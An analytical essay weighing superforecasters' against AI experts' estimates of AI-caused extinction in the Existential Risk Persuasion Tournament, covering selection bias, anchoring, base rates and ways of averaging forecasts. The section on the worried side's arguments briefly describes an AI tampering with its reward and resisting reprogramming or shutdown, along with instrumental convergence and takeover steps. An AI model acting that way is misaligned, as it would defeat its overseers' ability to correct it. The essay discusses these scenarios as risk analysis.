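The argument also requires that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts tend to be good at predicting events. Hadshar cites evidence of this for short-range questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. If accurate forecasters aren't less worried, then low estimates from people who are good at predicting others' forecasts carry less weight. The top fifth of the AI experts is also only five people.

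Karger and colleagues also note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that these participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when their forecasts would not soon be tested. That may be true, but someone who thinks AI will become deadly only once it is far more capable would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

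### Who becomes an AI risk expert

People often enter a field because they already think it matters. If the people who study AI risk are mostly those who already feared AI, a survey of AI risk experts will find that they are afraid, whether or not AI is dangerous. There is reason to suspect this of the XPT's experts, because 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup.

A group that size can move a median a long way. If every expert who had been to a meetup gave a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't, the median expert would be a non-attender who was more worried than about 86% of the other non-attenders. The two groups' estimates surely overlapped, and the 42% covers experts in every field, so the share among AI experts may be different. Still, the median can be high even if most experts outside the movement didn't give high estimates.

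Karger accepts much of this criticism, and adds that the experts may have been younger than most readers would expect. He contrasts the XPT with surveys by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which start from a defined list of computer science authors. Researchers who are worried about AI may still be more likely to reply to those surveys, and only about 17% of those invited answered the 2022 one.

Attending a meetup doesn't show where a belief came from. Some experts may have studied AI, become worried and then gone to meetups to find others who shared the worry. Selection makes the expert median weaker evidence for a high risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

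The nuclear forecasts are also evidence against the idea that experts simply adopted the movement's numbers. A commenter under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that the nuclear experts' median for extinction was 5.5 times Toby Ord's figure for existential catastrophe, the best-known estimate among effective altruists.

Selection affected the superforecasters as well. Karger recalled that three superforecasters turned down his invitation because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real, and they would rather "do some crossword puzzles". Those who did take part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also suspects that some of the most alarmed experts stayed away because they were busy trying to reduce the risks. This concerns him less, since the XPT experts' figures resemble those in earlier expert surveys.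 If both suspicions are right, superforecasters and experts in general disagree even more than those in the tournament did.

### Anchors and the wording experiment

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a recently seen number, even when it is a poor guide. FRI gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. Before any discussion, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 6%.

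The superforecasters' defenders think the group was better at resisting such numbers. Karger described an expert taking a forecast from Ord's book and a superforecaster answering, in his paraphrase, "that's just an opinion that you're deferring to". Several of the listed estimates came from a small circle of people who read one another's work, so four answers of 5% aren't independent.

An estimate can also end up near 5% because of the method used to reach it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached about 5% for existential catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six steps. He gave 65% to the first, that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically. He gave the next three 80%, 40% and 65%, and the first four multiply to about 14%. Some XPT participants used the same steps with their own numbers. But someone who knew nothing about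 any of the steps and wrote 60% for each would get 4.7%.

Anchors can also hold estimates down. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, thought many others had treated Ord's 10% as the extreme position and hadn't wanted to go above it. The experts' answers ranged from below one in a thousand to near certainty, so not all of them stayed close to 5%.

In one FRI survey, the public gave far lower answers as odds than as percentages. The survey began with 912 college graduates, whom FRI recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people for research studies. FRI asked them for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%. Both answers lie between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

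FRI then went back to the same people with a different version. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including these:

- a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2)
- dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000)
- a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million)

Participants filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

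Because FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the experiment can't separate their effects. In a follow-up, FRI removed the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list, which suggests that the examples mattered. Karger suggested that these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to say "very unlikely".

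People can use a percentage that way. Karger recalled an interviewer asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would wipe out humanity. She called herself an optimist and, by Karger's account, answered about 15%.

This supports the superforecasters' side, because it suggests that people may write a few per cent when they mean "small". But the lower answers are also hard to believe. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone, such as asteroids, at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's second answer, for all causes combined, is about 650 times lower, so the new wording probably replaced one distortion with another.

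Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the odds of being killed by lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

When Karger gave the interview in 2024, FRI hadn't run the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Both groups had answered in percentages, so if that format inflated the answers, the real risk could be below the superforecasters' figure too. The argument that it inflated mainly the experts' answers depends on superforecasters being better at handling small probabilities. But experts and superforecasters in the XPT gave almost identical medians for extinction from natural causes, around 0.004%. Experts were evidently willing to give very small numbers when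 they had a historical record to base them on.

### What the sceptics said about AI

Most of the arguments so far concern the people making the forecasts. The teams' written rationales, which Hadshar quotes at length, also contain reasons for thinking the risk is low.

Many sceptics began by pointing to past hype. One team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism", and another mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil's failed predictions. This is a good reason to distrust confident dates but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because forecasters had started to make the opposite mistake by 2022. A third team pointed to a recent tournament on the website Hypermind, where forecasters had underestimated AI's progress on most benchmarks. AI has since progressed faster than the superforecasters predicted, too.

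The superforecasters' best argument was probably that people in remote places are hard to kill. One team noted that uncontacted peoples alone number around 10,000, twice the XPT's threshold for extinction. Another team wrote, "We would not expect an AGI to exterminate all the world's racoon population", since raccoons pose no threat to it.

That argument assumes that the AI has to hunt people down, but people could also die as a side effect of something else it does. In one team's far-fetched example, an AI removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, which would kill people everywhere, even in places as remote as the Sahara.

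Sceptics also doubted that intelligence alone would give an AI the means to cause a catastrophe. One team argued that designing a new pathogen takes knowledge nobody has yet, and that getting this knowledge takes a lot of laboratory work. The AI might need help from the people it meant to kill. The armed forces of several nuclear powers could also attack it while it was acquiring chips, mines and factories. Another team thought forecasters tend to "under-forecast 'defense'" when they have no past cases to go on. These obstacles would slow an attacker and give people time to notice. The argument is less convincing for an AI that waits until people depend on it, or one that invents methods nobody has considered.

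Some of the sceptics' confidence that humans will keep control of AI is hard to justify. One rationale read, "A human will always be kept in the loop to safeguard runaway AI". Other participants replied that armies want faster decisions and companies want efficiency, so both have reasons to remove the human.

The last argument is that if a rogue AI could wipe out humanity only by winning some kind of war, then forecasting extinction is partly a matter of geopolitics, which is the superforecasters' own subject. AI researchers know about software, but most have no special knowledge of how governments respond to threats or which weapons are feasible. Superforecasters have shown that they can judge what governments will do.

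The superforecasters showed their skill on questions with many past cases to learn from, but no state has ever fought an opponent more intelligent than humans. The outcome of such a conflict would also depend on how capable the AI was, which is a technical question. Nuclear proliferation is a closer precedent than most IARPA questions because it also depends on both engineering and politics, and specialists forecast it better than generalists did. But many of those specialists had studied nuclear strategy as well as the weapons, while an AI researcher who has never worked on security has only the technical preparation.

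## The case for trusting the domain experts

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Someone forecasting whether a president will leave office this year can count how often presidents in comparable countries did so, then adjust for this one's circumstances. There is no similar record of civilisations building machines more capable than themselves. People who favour the experts say the lack of a base rate removes the superforecasters' main advantage and makes technical understanding more valuable than it is in geopolitics.

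### Base rates for something new

Some superforecasters used base rates anyway. In one rationale that Hadshar quotes, team members considered extinction very unlikely on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". But the base rate of something that has never happened depends almost entirely on what the forecaster chooses to count.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, shows how much. Suppose an event hasn't happened in *n* years, and the forecaster began with no idea of its yearly probability. The rule gives the chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* years as

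*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

There are 78 years from 2022 to 2100. If the forecaster starts counting in 1956, when AI research got its name, *n* is 66 and the rule gives a 78/145, or 54%, chance of extinction from AI. If she counts the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed, the same rule gives 0.04%. Nobody should believe either number, and they differ more than a thousandfold.

Forecasters can still look for partial precedents. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes (groups of similar past cases) for catastrophes from superhuman AI. He accepts that such AI is "in a real sense unprecedented" but thinks some classes, or at least analogies, are available. Past technologies that people feared would end the world suggest a risk near zero, while the extinctions of large animals after humans reached their continents suggest a much higher one. To choose between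 these classes, a forecaster has to judge whether advanced AI will be more like a tool or a rival species, which depends partly on how AI works.

Most people also know far less about AI than about politics. Anyone who has followed the news for decades has a usable idea of how governments behave, but in 2022 few people outside the field knew as much about how neural networks behave.

This is a good argument for listening to people who understand AI, but a weaker one for trusting the XPT's expert median, because not everyone counted as an expert necessarily had that understanding. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning", though he met only a small fraction of the participants. He thought the experts were more competent in their fields than pundits or politicians,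 and so likely to beat random guesses, but maybe not by much. A sceptical participant similarly complained that most of the worried people he met had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. One of the superforecasters who doubted the danger had a PhD in the subject.

### What earlier timelines would change

The superforecasters' low risk estimates rest partly on their expectation that powerful AI will arrive late, if at all. They gave transformative AI only a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, although their inputs to Cotra's model implied about 35%. Someone who thinks those timelines are too long should also think the superforecasters' risk estimates are too low.

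The closing survey allows a rough estimate of how much a higher chance of AGI by 2070 would raise the superforecasters' extinction forecast. Their median for extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070, was 1%. Raising their 13% chance of AGI by 2070 to 35% therefore adds at most 0.22 × 1%, or 0.22 percentage points. That would nearly double the 0.225% chance they gave to extinction from AI. But even if AGI by 2070 were certain, their forecast would be only 1%, a third of the AI experts' 3%.

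If AGI arrived earlier, there would also be more time for something to go wrong before 2100. The superforecasters' median rose to 3% when the deadline moved to 2200, so a superforecaster who came to expect AGI in the 2030s might put extinction by 2100 between 1% and 3%. The AI experts would presumably raise their estimates too, since they gave 6% for 2100 when they assumed AGI by 2070.

FRI's later study of the same disagreement, which brought together 22 people who were either very worried about AI or very sceptical of the risk, suggests that timelines aren't the main source of it. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said the sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, and the worried group gave 88%. Yet *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that the sceptics,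 who were mainly superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, while the worried experts put it at 20%. Some of the sceptics may have expected such AI only in the 2080s or 2090s, so timing could still matter. But people can expect very capable AI this century and still consider a catastrophe by 2100 very unlikely.

### Participants' accounts of the debate

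After FRI published its results, several participants complained online about the quality of the discussion. McCluskey wrote that many superforecasters took recent progress in AI for the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had some success with a man who found it mysterious how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical work on cause and effect, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable.

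McCluskey partly blamed the format. The debates lasted nearly three months, but he thought they mostly stopped producing anything new after a couple of weeks. He suspected that most of the changes of mind were "the blind leading the blind". The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more of the 59. He would rather have spent the time discussing when an AGI with the wrong goals would become dangerous, and how suddenly AGI would go from human to superhuman ability.

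Other participants gave harsher accounts. One saw people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, and someone forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. Another believed FRI had counted him as a superforecaster when he wasn't one. He said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. A third had the impression that FRI wasn't very strict in selecting superforecasters.

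McCluskey raised his estimate of the risk of extinction from non-human causes by 2100 from 0.01% to 2%, mainly because he thought an alien police force might be watching Earth and grow nervous about human plans to colonise space. His new estimate was more than 400 times the superforecasters' median.

Some participants had a better experience. One found most of the best discussions came in the later stages. Another said that several members of his team wrote detailed, well-supported rationales and most of the others made an acceptable effort. His team discussed AI a lot, but few people changed their minds. An expert who replied to McCluskey's post said he had convinced quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning considerations they hadn't thought of and correcting misreadings of the questions.

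These are the recollections of perhaps a dozen people out of 169. Each saw little beyond their own team, and people with a grievance are more likely to post. The recollections are good evidence that some teams barely talked and some participants didn't take the questions seriously, but not of how common this was.

A few absurd answers hardly affect a median, but a few wrongly labelled superforecasters could matter more. The group's median forecast for extinction from AI fell by about two-fifths because ten people did not take the closing survey, so reclassifying a handful might move it by a similar amount. But the experts' median was eight times the superforecasters', and a handful of errors cannot explain a gap that large.

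The complaints also apply to the experts. A software engineer who signed up after reading about the tournament on a blog assumed, to his surprise, that FRI had counted him as an expert, and he admitted to procrastinating through the later months. A biology expert said he went along with everyone else's predictions on AI. If lack of effort is a reason to distrust the tournament, it applies to the experts' median as well as the superforecasters'.

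Shallow discussion in the XPT would be a reason to trust the experts only if superforecasters became more worried once they studied the subject properly. FRI's later study is the best test of that. Participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on AI alone, and Karger thought that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments, but neither side changed its view much. FRI had recruited people with unusually strong views, who may have been harder to persuade than a typical superforecaster. Still, it's hard to argue that the XPT's sceptics doubted the risk mainly because nobody had explained the argument to them.

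### Samotsvety's higher estimate

Some forecasters with excellent records were far more worried than the XPT's superforecasters. In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, Samotsvety (2022) estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) would take over by 2100. Eleven members of the group gave forecasts, and the member who collected them dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the rest as odds.

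The questions differed from the XPT's. A takeover doesn't require anyone to die, whereas the XPT counted only mass deaths. Samotsvety's 25% also assumes that no other catastrophe happens before sufficiently advanced AI exists. The middle column below covers the five members who weren't heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined.

| Question | All 11 members | Five members | XPT superforecasters |
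|---|---|---|---|
| AI disaster by 2100 | 25% (takeover) | 14% (takeover) | 2.13% (catastrophe), 0.38% (extinction) |
| Disaster assuming AGI by 2070 | 38% (existential catastrophe) | 23% (existential catastrophe) | 1% (extinction by 2100), 3% (extinction by 2200) |
| Arrival of AGI | 32% within 20 years | 26% within 20 years | 13% by 2070 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because both groups used almost the same definition of AGI. Samotsvety thought AGI was at least twice as likely as the XPT's superforecasters did, even though its forecast covered 28 fewer years, so the two groups did disagree about timelines. It's harder to tell how much of the difference in the other rows comes from wording. Someone who expects AI to take control but keep most people alive could give 25% for a takeover and 1% for extinction without contradicting themselves.

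The group was also small, with eleven people whose answers on takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The founders had forecast together as a team, and they invited others mostly for their accuracy but sometimes through social connections. The group admits that this tilted its membership towards effective altruism. The five outsiders gave lower numbers, which suggests that the tilt had some effect, although 14% is still high.

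Most members had at least read Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. The member who compiled the forecasts had expected plenty of scepticism, but almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070. This is some evidence that good forecasters who study the argument can find it convincing, though reading one long case for worrying could also have raised their estimates.

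Samotsvety's forecasts only weakly support deferring to AI experts. When the same member ranked the sources he would defer to, he gave the most weight to individuals with good judgement who had spent a great deal of time on this particular risk. He ranked AI experts with good judgement who hadn't thought much about existential risk below superforecasters. He was least sure about that placement, but thought most AI experts held "incoherent and poor views" on the distant future of AI.

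### The worried side's arguments

Readers who can judge the arguments themselves don't have to choose whom to trust. In the rationales that Hadshar quotes, the worried participants began with the speed of progress. One forecaster listed four recent systems from Google and its sister company DeepMind: PaLM, which writes text; Minerva, which solves math problems; AlphaCode, which writes programs; and Imagen, which makes pictures. He thought most researchers ten years earlier would have considered any of these very unlikely by 2022. Another team pointed out that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it, and expected larger models to pick up more abilities this way.

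Fast progress is dangerous only if the resulting systems do things people don't want. One team's AI expert explained how that could happen with a system that learns by maximising a numerical reward:

1. The system finds that tampering with the reward is easier than doing the work that is supposed to earn it.
2. It foresees that anyone who notices will want to reprogram it or shut it down.
3. To protect its reward, it has to stop people from doing either.

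An AI system could have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the broader idea that systems with very different goals would all have these reasons.

The worried participants doubted that people would fix such a system before it became powerful, though ordinarily they could. Companies and countries profit in the short term from moving quickly, and safety research was falling behind. Hypermind forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one somewhat related to safety. One team also feared that people "may not get many chances" to correct a mistake with a very powerful system. If making a model four times larger unexpectedly produced AGI, nobody would have prepared for it.

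The argument about rewards is the easiest to dispute, because it assumes that the AI plans ahead and cares about the reward itself. The software engineer who admitted to procrastinating had put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% during the tournament. After ChatGPT came out, he lowered this to between 2% and 2.5%, because language models seemed to be capable without having goals of their own. Companies have since built agents from language models that carry out long tasks, so his reason for lowering the estimate is weaker now.

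### Twelve steps to extinction

Even if the experts are right about how AI systems will behave, they may not know how societies will respond. The man McCluskey had referred to Pearl later joined FRI's follow-up study as a sceptic, and he listed twelve steps that he thought would have to happen before AI could cause extinction. In his list, someone has to build AGI, then superintelligence, then a superintelligence that is good at everything. Other steps concern robots, cheap energy, global infrastructure, public acceptance, and governments and armies giving up power. Finally, monitoring has to fail and the AI has to be able to kill everyone before people can respond.

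He suggested that the gap between a risk of about 30% and one of 1% comes from giving each of twelve steps a probability of 90% or 70%, since 0.9¹² is 28% and 0.7¹² is 1.4%. Two people can therefore agree that every step is likely and still give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of about twenty. Most of the steps are about economics and politics, where AI researchers have no obvious advantage. The superforecaster with the machine learning PhD said that personal computers took decades to show up in productivity statistics, and he expected societies to be similarly slow to hand work over to AI.

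The worried side can answer that the twelve steps depend on one another, because a superintelligence could help design robots, find cheaper energy and persuade governments to trust it. Suppose someone gives 70% to each of the three steps about building the AI, but thinks that such an AI would make each of the other nine 95% likely. The chance of all twelve happening is then 0.7³ × 0.95⁹, or about 22%. The sceptic accepted that some steps would make others more likely, but he evidently didn't expect the effect to be so strong. Much of the disagreement is about how far intelligence can overcome physical and political obstacles, and neither AI experts nor superforecasters have a record of answering that question correctly.

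### Familiarity with AI safety

Perhaps sceptical AI experts simply haven't encountered the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with statements about AI risk. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

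People who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger on a more specific question, whether people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Of those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

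Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. The link between knowing the research and worrying about AI could equally run the other way, because people who already worry have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Similarly, people who believe in astrology are probably more likely than others to be able to define "rising sign", but that isn't evidence that astrology is true.

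The sample makes the link harder to interpret. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, the Cambridge ERA:AI programme, which also funded the survey. They made up about a tenth of respondents, but they knew the safety terms and were much more worried than everyone else, so they could account for much of a correlation this small.

Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read. Some read warnings about AI or other technologies, and others read a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have made people more worried, but any changes were too small to distinguish from chance. However, the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people continued past that stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could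 have detected only a large effect.

The survey also complicates the argument for trusting experts because of their technical knowledge. Safety researchers strongly disagreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, so both leaned slightly towards agreeing. Yet the safety researchers knew less than the others about some of the harder machine learning concepts. On these figures, someone who defers to the people who know most about building AI would be less worried than someone who defers to those who study its dangers.

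## The case for combining the two groups' forecasts

A reader who can't tell whether superforecasters or AI experts are more reliable can average their forecasts. An average is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it, and the Good Judgment Project's formula for combining forecasts may explain part of its lead over the intelligence analysts. For extinction from AI by 2100, though, the result depends heavily on the method of averaging.

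### Bias and noise

Think of each forecast as the truth plus two errors. One is a bias *b* that the whole group shares, perhaps because its members have read the same books. The other is personal noise, which differs from person to person, has variance σ² and comes out at zero on average. If one person's noise has nothing to do with another's, the average of *n* people has an expected squared error of

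*b*² + σ²/*n*

If the bias is 3 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a single forecaster is typically off by 10.4 points, the average of 30 forecasters by 3.5, and the average of 88 by 3.2. Adding more forecasters cannot bring the typical error below the 3-point bias.

The XPT forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity clearly show a bias that both groups shared. The superforecasters' median was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the Forecasting Research Institute puts the actual cost at $7.50. Averaging the two medians gives $4.00, which is further from that cost than the superforecasters' median alone. Both groups also underestimated progress in AI.

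Averaging works better when two groups err in opposite directions, because their biases partly cancel. Even when they don't, there is a guarantee. Let *x* and *y* be the two forecasts, and let *t* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

((*x* + *y*)/2 − *t*)² = ½[(*x* − *t*)² + (*y* − *t*)²] − ((*x* − *y*)/2)²

The midpoint's squared error equals the average of the two groups' squared errors minus the square of half the gap between their forecasts. Averaging the forecasts is therefore better than tossing a coin to decide which group to believe. But the benefit is small here, because for forecasts of 3% and 0.38% the reduction in squared error is only 0.00017. A person with good reason to think one group is more accurate may do better by using only that group's forecast.

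### The median on resolved questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides the best evidence on how well combining forecasts worked in the XPT. It covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts. If accuracy scores follow a bell curve, that is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th.

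The most accurate group of participants outperformed the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations. On these questions, combining participants' forecasts improved accuracy by more than five times that amount.

FRI also compared the forecasts with two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants didn't beat either formula. The median forecast did slightly better than assuming no change, though the evidence for this is weak, and it didn't beat the trend. FRI's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple formulas predict well.

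These results are less relevant to extinction. There is no trend in human extinctions to extend, and a forecast of no change is a forecast that everyone survives. The median of 3% already combines the answers of 29 AI experts, and the median of 0.38% those of 88 superforecasters, which should have removed much of the personal noise within each group. Most of the remaining gap is probably a difference in outlook, and averaging can't show which outlook is correct.

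### Two ways to average

The arithmetic mean of 3% and 0.38% is (3 + 0.38)/2, or 1.69%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. It takes three steps:

1. Turn the probabilities into odds: 0.03/0.97 = 0.03093, and 0.0038/0.9962 = 0.003814.
2. Multiply the odds and take the square root: √(0.03093 × 0.003814) = 0.01086.
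3. Turn the result back into a probability: 0.01086/1.01086 = 1.07%.

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so people also call it averaging log odds.

The choice of averaging method matters more when the disagreement is wider. In FRI's 2023 follow-up study, the worried group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The arithmetic mean is 10.1%. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of 0.25 × 0.0012, or 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%, about a sixth of the arithmetic mean.

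If the sceptics had answered one in a million instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would have fallen only from 10.1% to 10.0%, but the geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.05%. If they had answered zero, the geometric mean would have been zero, whatever the worried group answered. Six superforecasters in the XPT answered zero for extinction from AI by 2100, so the geometric mean of all 117 individual answers is zero unless someone removes or adjusts those six.

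Medians avoid this problem in a large panel, but they don't offer a third option for combining two camps' forecasts, because the median of two numbers is their arithmetic mean.

### When each rule makes sense

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, defends the arithmetic mean for someone who believes that one source is roughly right but has no idea which. By this reasoning, a person who thinks the experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to be right should average their forecasts of 3% and 0.38%.

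Arithmetic means also keep probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, each event should get a third. Averaging log odds gives each about 32.5%, which leaves 2.5% unassigned. A commenter suggested scaling the results up to total 100%. The author objected that the answer for the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

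The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently than the arithmetic mean. For example, an accident might occur that both camps in the follow-up study agree is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is if one isn't. Each camp would multiply its odds by four, so the worried group would go from 20% to 50% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.48%. With the geometric mean, the combined forecast is 6.5% whether one averages before or after the camps update. With the arithmetic mean, it is 31% if one averages first and 25% if the camps update first. The arithmetic results differ because the accident is also evidence about whom to trust. The worried group thought such an accident more likely, so it deserves more weight afterwards, but a plain average of the updated forecasts still weights the camps equally.

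Some practical evidence supports averaging log odds. A commenter under the LessWrong post said that on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, medians and averages of log odds consistently beat averages of probabilities. The commenter also simulated experts who watched the same events but stopped at different times. Averaging log odds did better in the simulation because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had watched longer and knew more.

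It's doubtful that this holds for forecasts of extinction from AI. A superforecaster who writes 0.0001% may know something that a colleague who writes 0.5% doesn't, or may just be more comfortable with small numbers. The higher forecast can also reflect special knowledge. The LessWrong author imagines two people forecasting the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million, and the other gives a particular sequence 10%. The second person seems to know something about the coin that the first doesn't.

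### Pushing the average further out

Some forecasters also extremise the average, which means moving it away from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than one. They do this to correct for people being too cautious because each has seen only part of the evidence.

For example, two people start at 50%, find separate evidence, and each arrive at 25%. Each person's evidence favours "no" by three to one. Together, their evidence favours "no" by nine to one, so the right combined forecast is 10%, lower than either person's own. Raising the average odds to the power of two gives exactly this answer.

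But the same two forecasts can also justify a higher combined forecast. If both people started at 10% and separate evidence raised each to 25%, the combined forecast should be 50%. Whether to adjust the combined forecast up or down therefore depends on where they started.

There is no agreed starting probability for AI extinction. If both groups had started at 50% and found completely separate evidence, their medians of 3% and 0.38% would combine to 0.012%, but if they had started at 0.1%, the combined figure would be 10.5%.

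The two groups didn't have separate evidence. FRI gave participants the same list of earlier estimates, then had them swap arguments for months. Extremising would count much of that shared material twice. Even a mild version, raising the odds to the power of 1.5, turns the 1.07% average into 0.11%, less than a third of the more optimistic group's estimate.

Differences in outlook are a problem for ordinary averages too. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) compares participants' forecasts of the chance that natural disasters, such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The third of participants who were most worried about AI put the chance at 0.14%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Knowledge of AI is almost no help in forecasting asteroid strikes, so the first group probably tends to give higher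 numbers in general, or the second group lower ones.

If that habit explains much of the disagreement about AI, it is useful to ask which group's habit is closer to the truth for rare disasters. Either group could be right, or neither, and there is no particular reason for the correct forecast to lie halfway between theirs, whether measured in probabilities or log odds.

### How much weight each group gets

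A simple average of the two medians gives each group half the weight, even though there were three times as many superforecasters as AI experts. Giving each person equal weight would make the result depend on how many of each FRI recruited. The table shows the combined chance of extinction from AI by 2100 under each method. The first three rows use the medians of the full groups, and the last uses the medians of the people who best predicted others' forecasts.

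| Weighting | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Half to each group | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| By headcount, with 88 superforecasters and 29 experts | 1.03% | 0.64% |
| By headcount, if the numbers had been reversed | 2.35% | 1.81% |
| Half to the top fifth of each group | 0.16% | 0.15% |

If FRI had recruited 88 AI experts and 29 superforecasters, the arithmetic mean weighted by headcount would have more than doubled without anyone changing their mind. A median of all the individual answers also depends on who was recruited. It must lie between the two groups' medians, and recruiting more of one group tends to move it towards that group's median. The highest figure in the table is about 16 times the lowest, a wider gap than the eightfold difference between the groups.

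Weighting forecasts by each person's track record would make recruitment matter less. According to Himmelstein and colleagues, the Good Judgment Project did this by developing formulas that relied more on its best forecasters while keeping the benefits of a large crowd. It could do so because it had scored its forecasters on many similar questions.

The two groups in the XPT were about equally accurate on the resolved questions, so those scores give little reason to favour either group. They also give little reason to expect that reweighting individual forecasters would change the answer, because FRI found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. The low figures in the table's last row come from instead rewarding skill at predicting other people's forecasts, which has not been shown to be linked to accuracy about 2100.

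Clancy looked for track records elsewhere. In one study, academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of development programmes two to nine years ahead. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the true answer.

In another, biosecurity experts and futurists forecast biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 expected attacks and their lowest to 1.23. Apparently only one attack happened, which Clancy takes as modest support for the lower numbers. The support is very modest, because if attacks happened independently and the expected number was 2.75, there would still have been about a 24% chance of seeing one or none.

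Based on this evidence and the forecasts described above, Clancy gives the superforecasters about a three in four chance of being right about extinction from engineered pathogens. Weighting each group by its number of members would, by coincidence, give the superforecasters almost exactly the same weight on AI.

### What the number is for

The best way to combine forecasts depends partly on how the result will be used. Someone who wants to minimise expected harm, and is unsure which group to believe, should use the arithmetic mean. With about eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance means about 30 million. Someone who thinks the two forecasts are equally likely to be right should expect 135 million deaths, which is 1.69% of eight billion. The geometric mean of odds would give 86 million, which is too low for someone with those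 beliefs.

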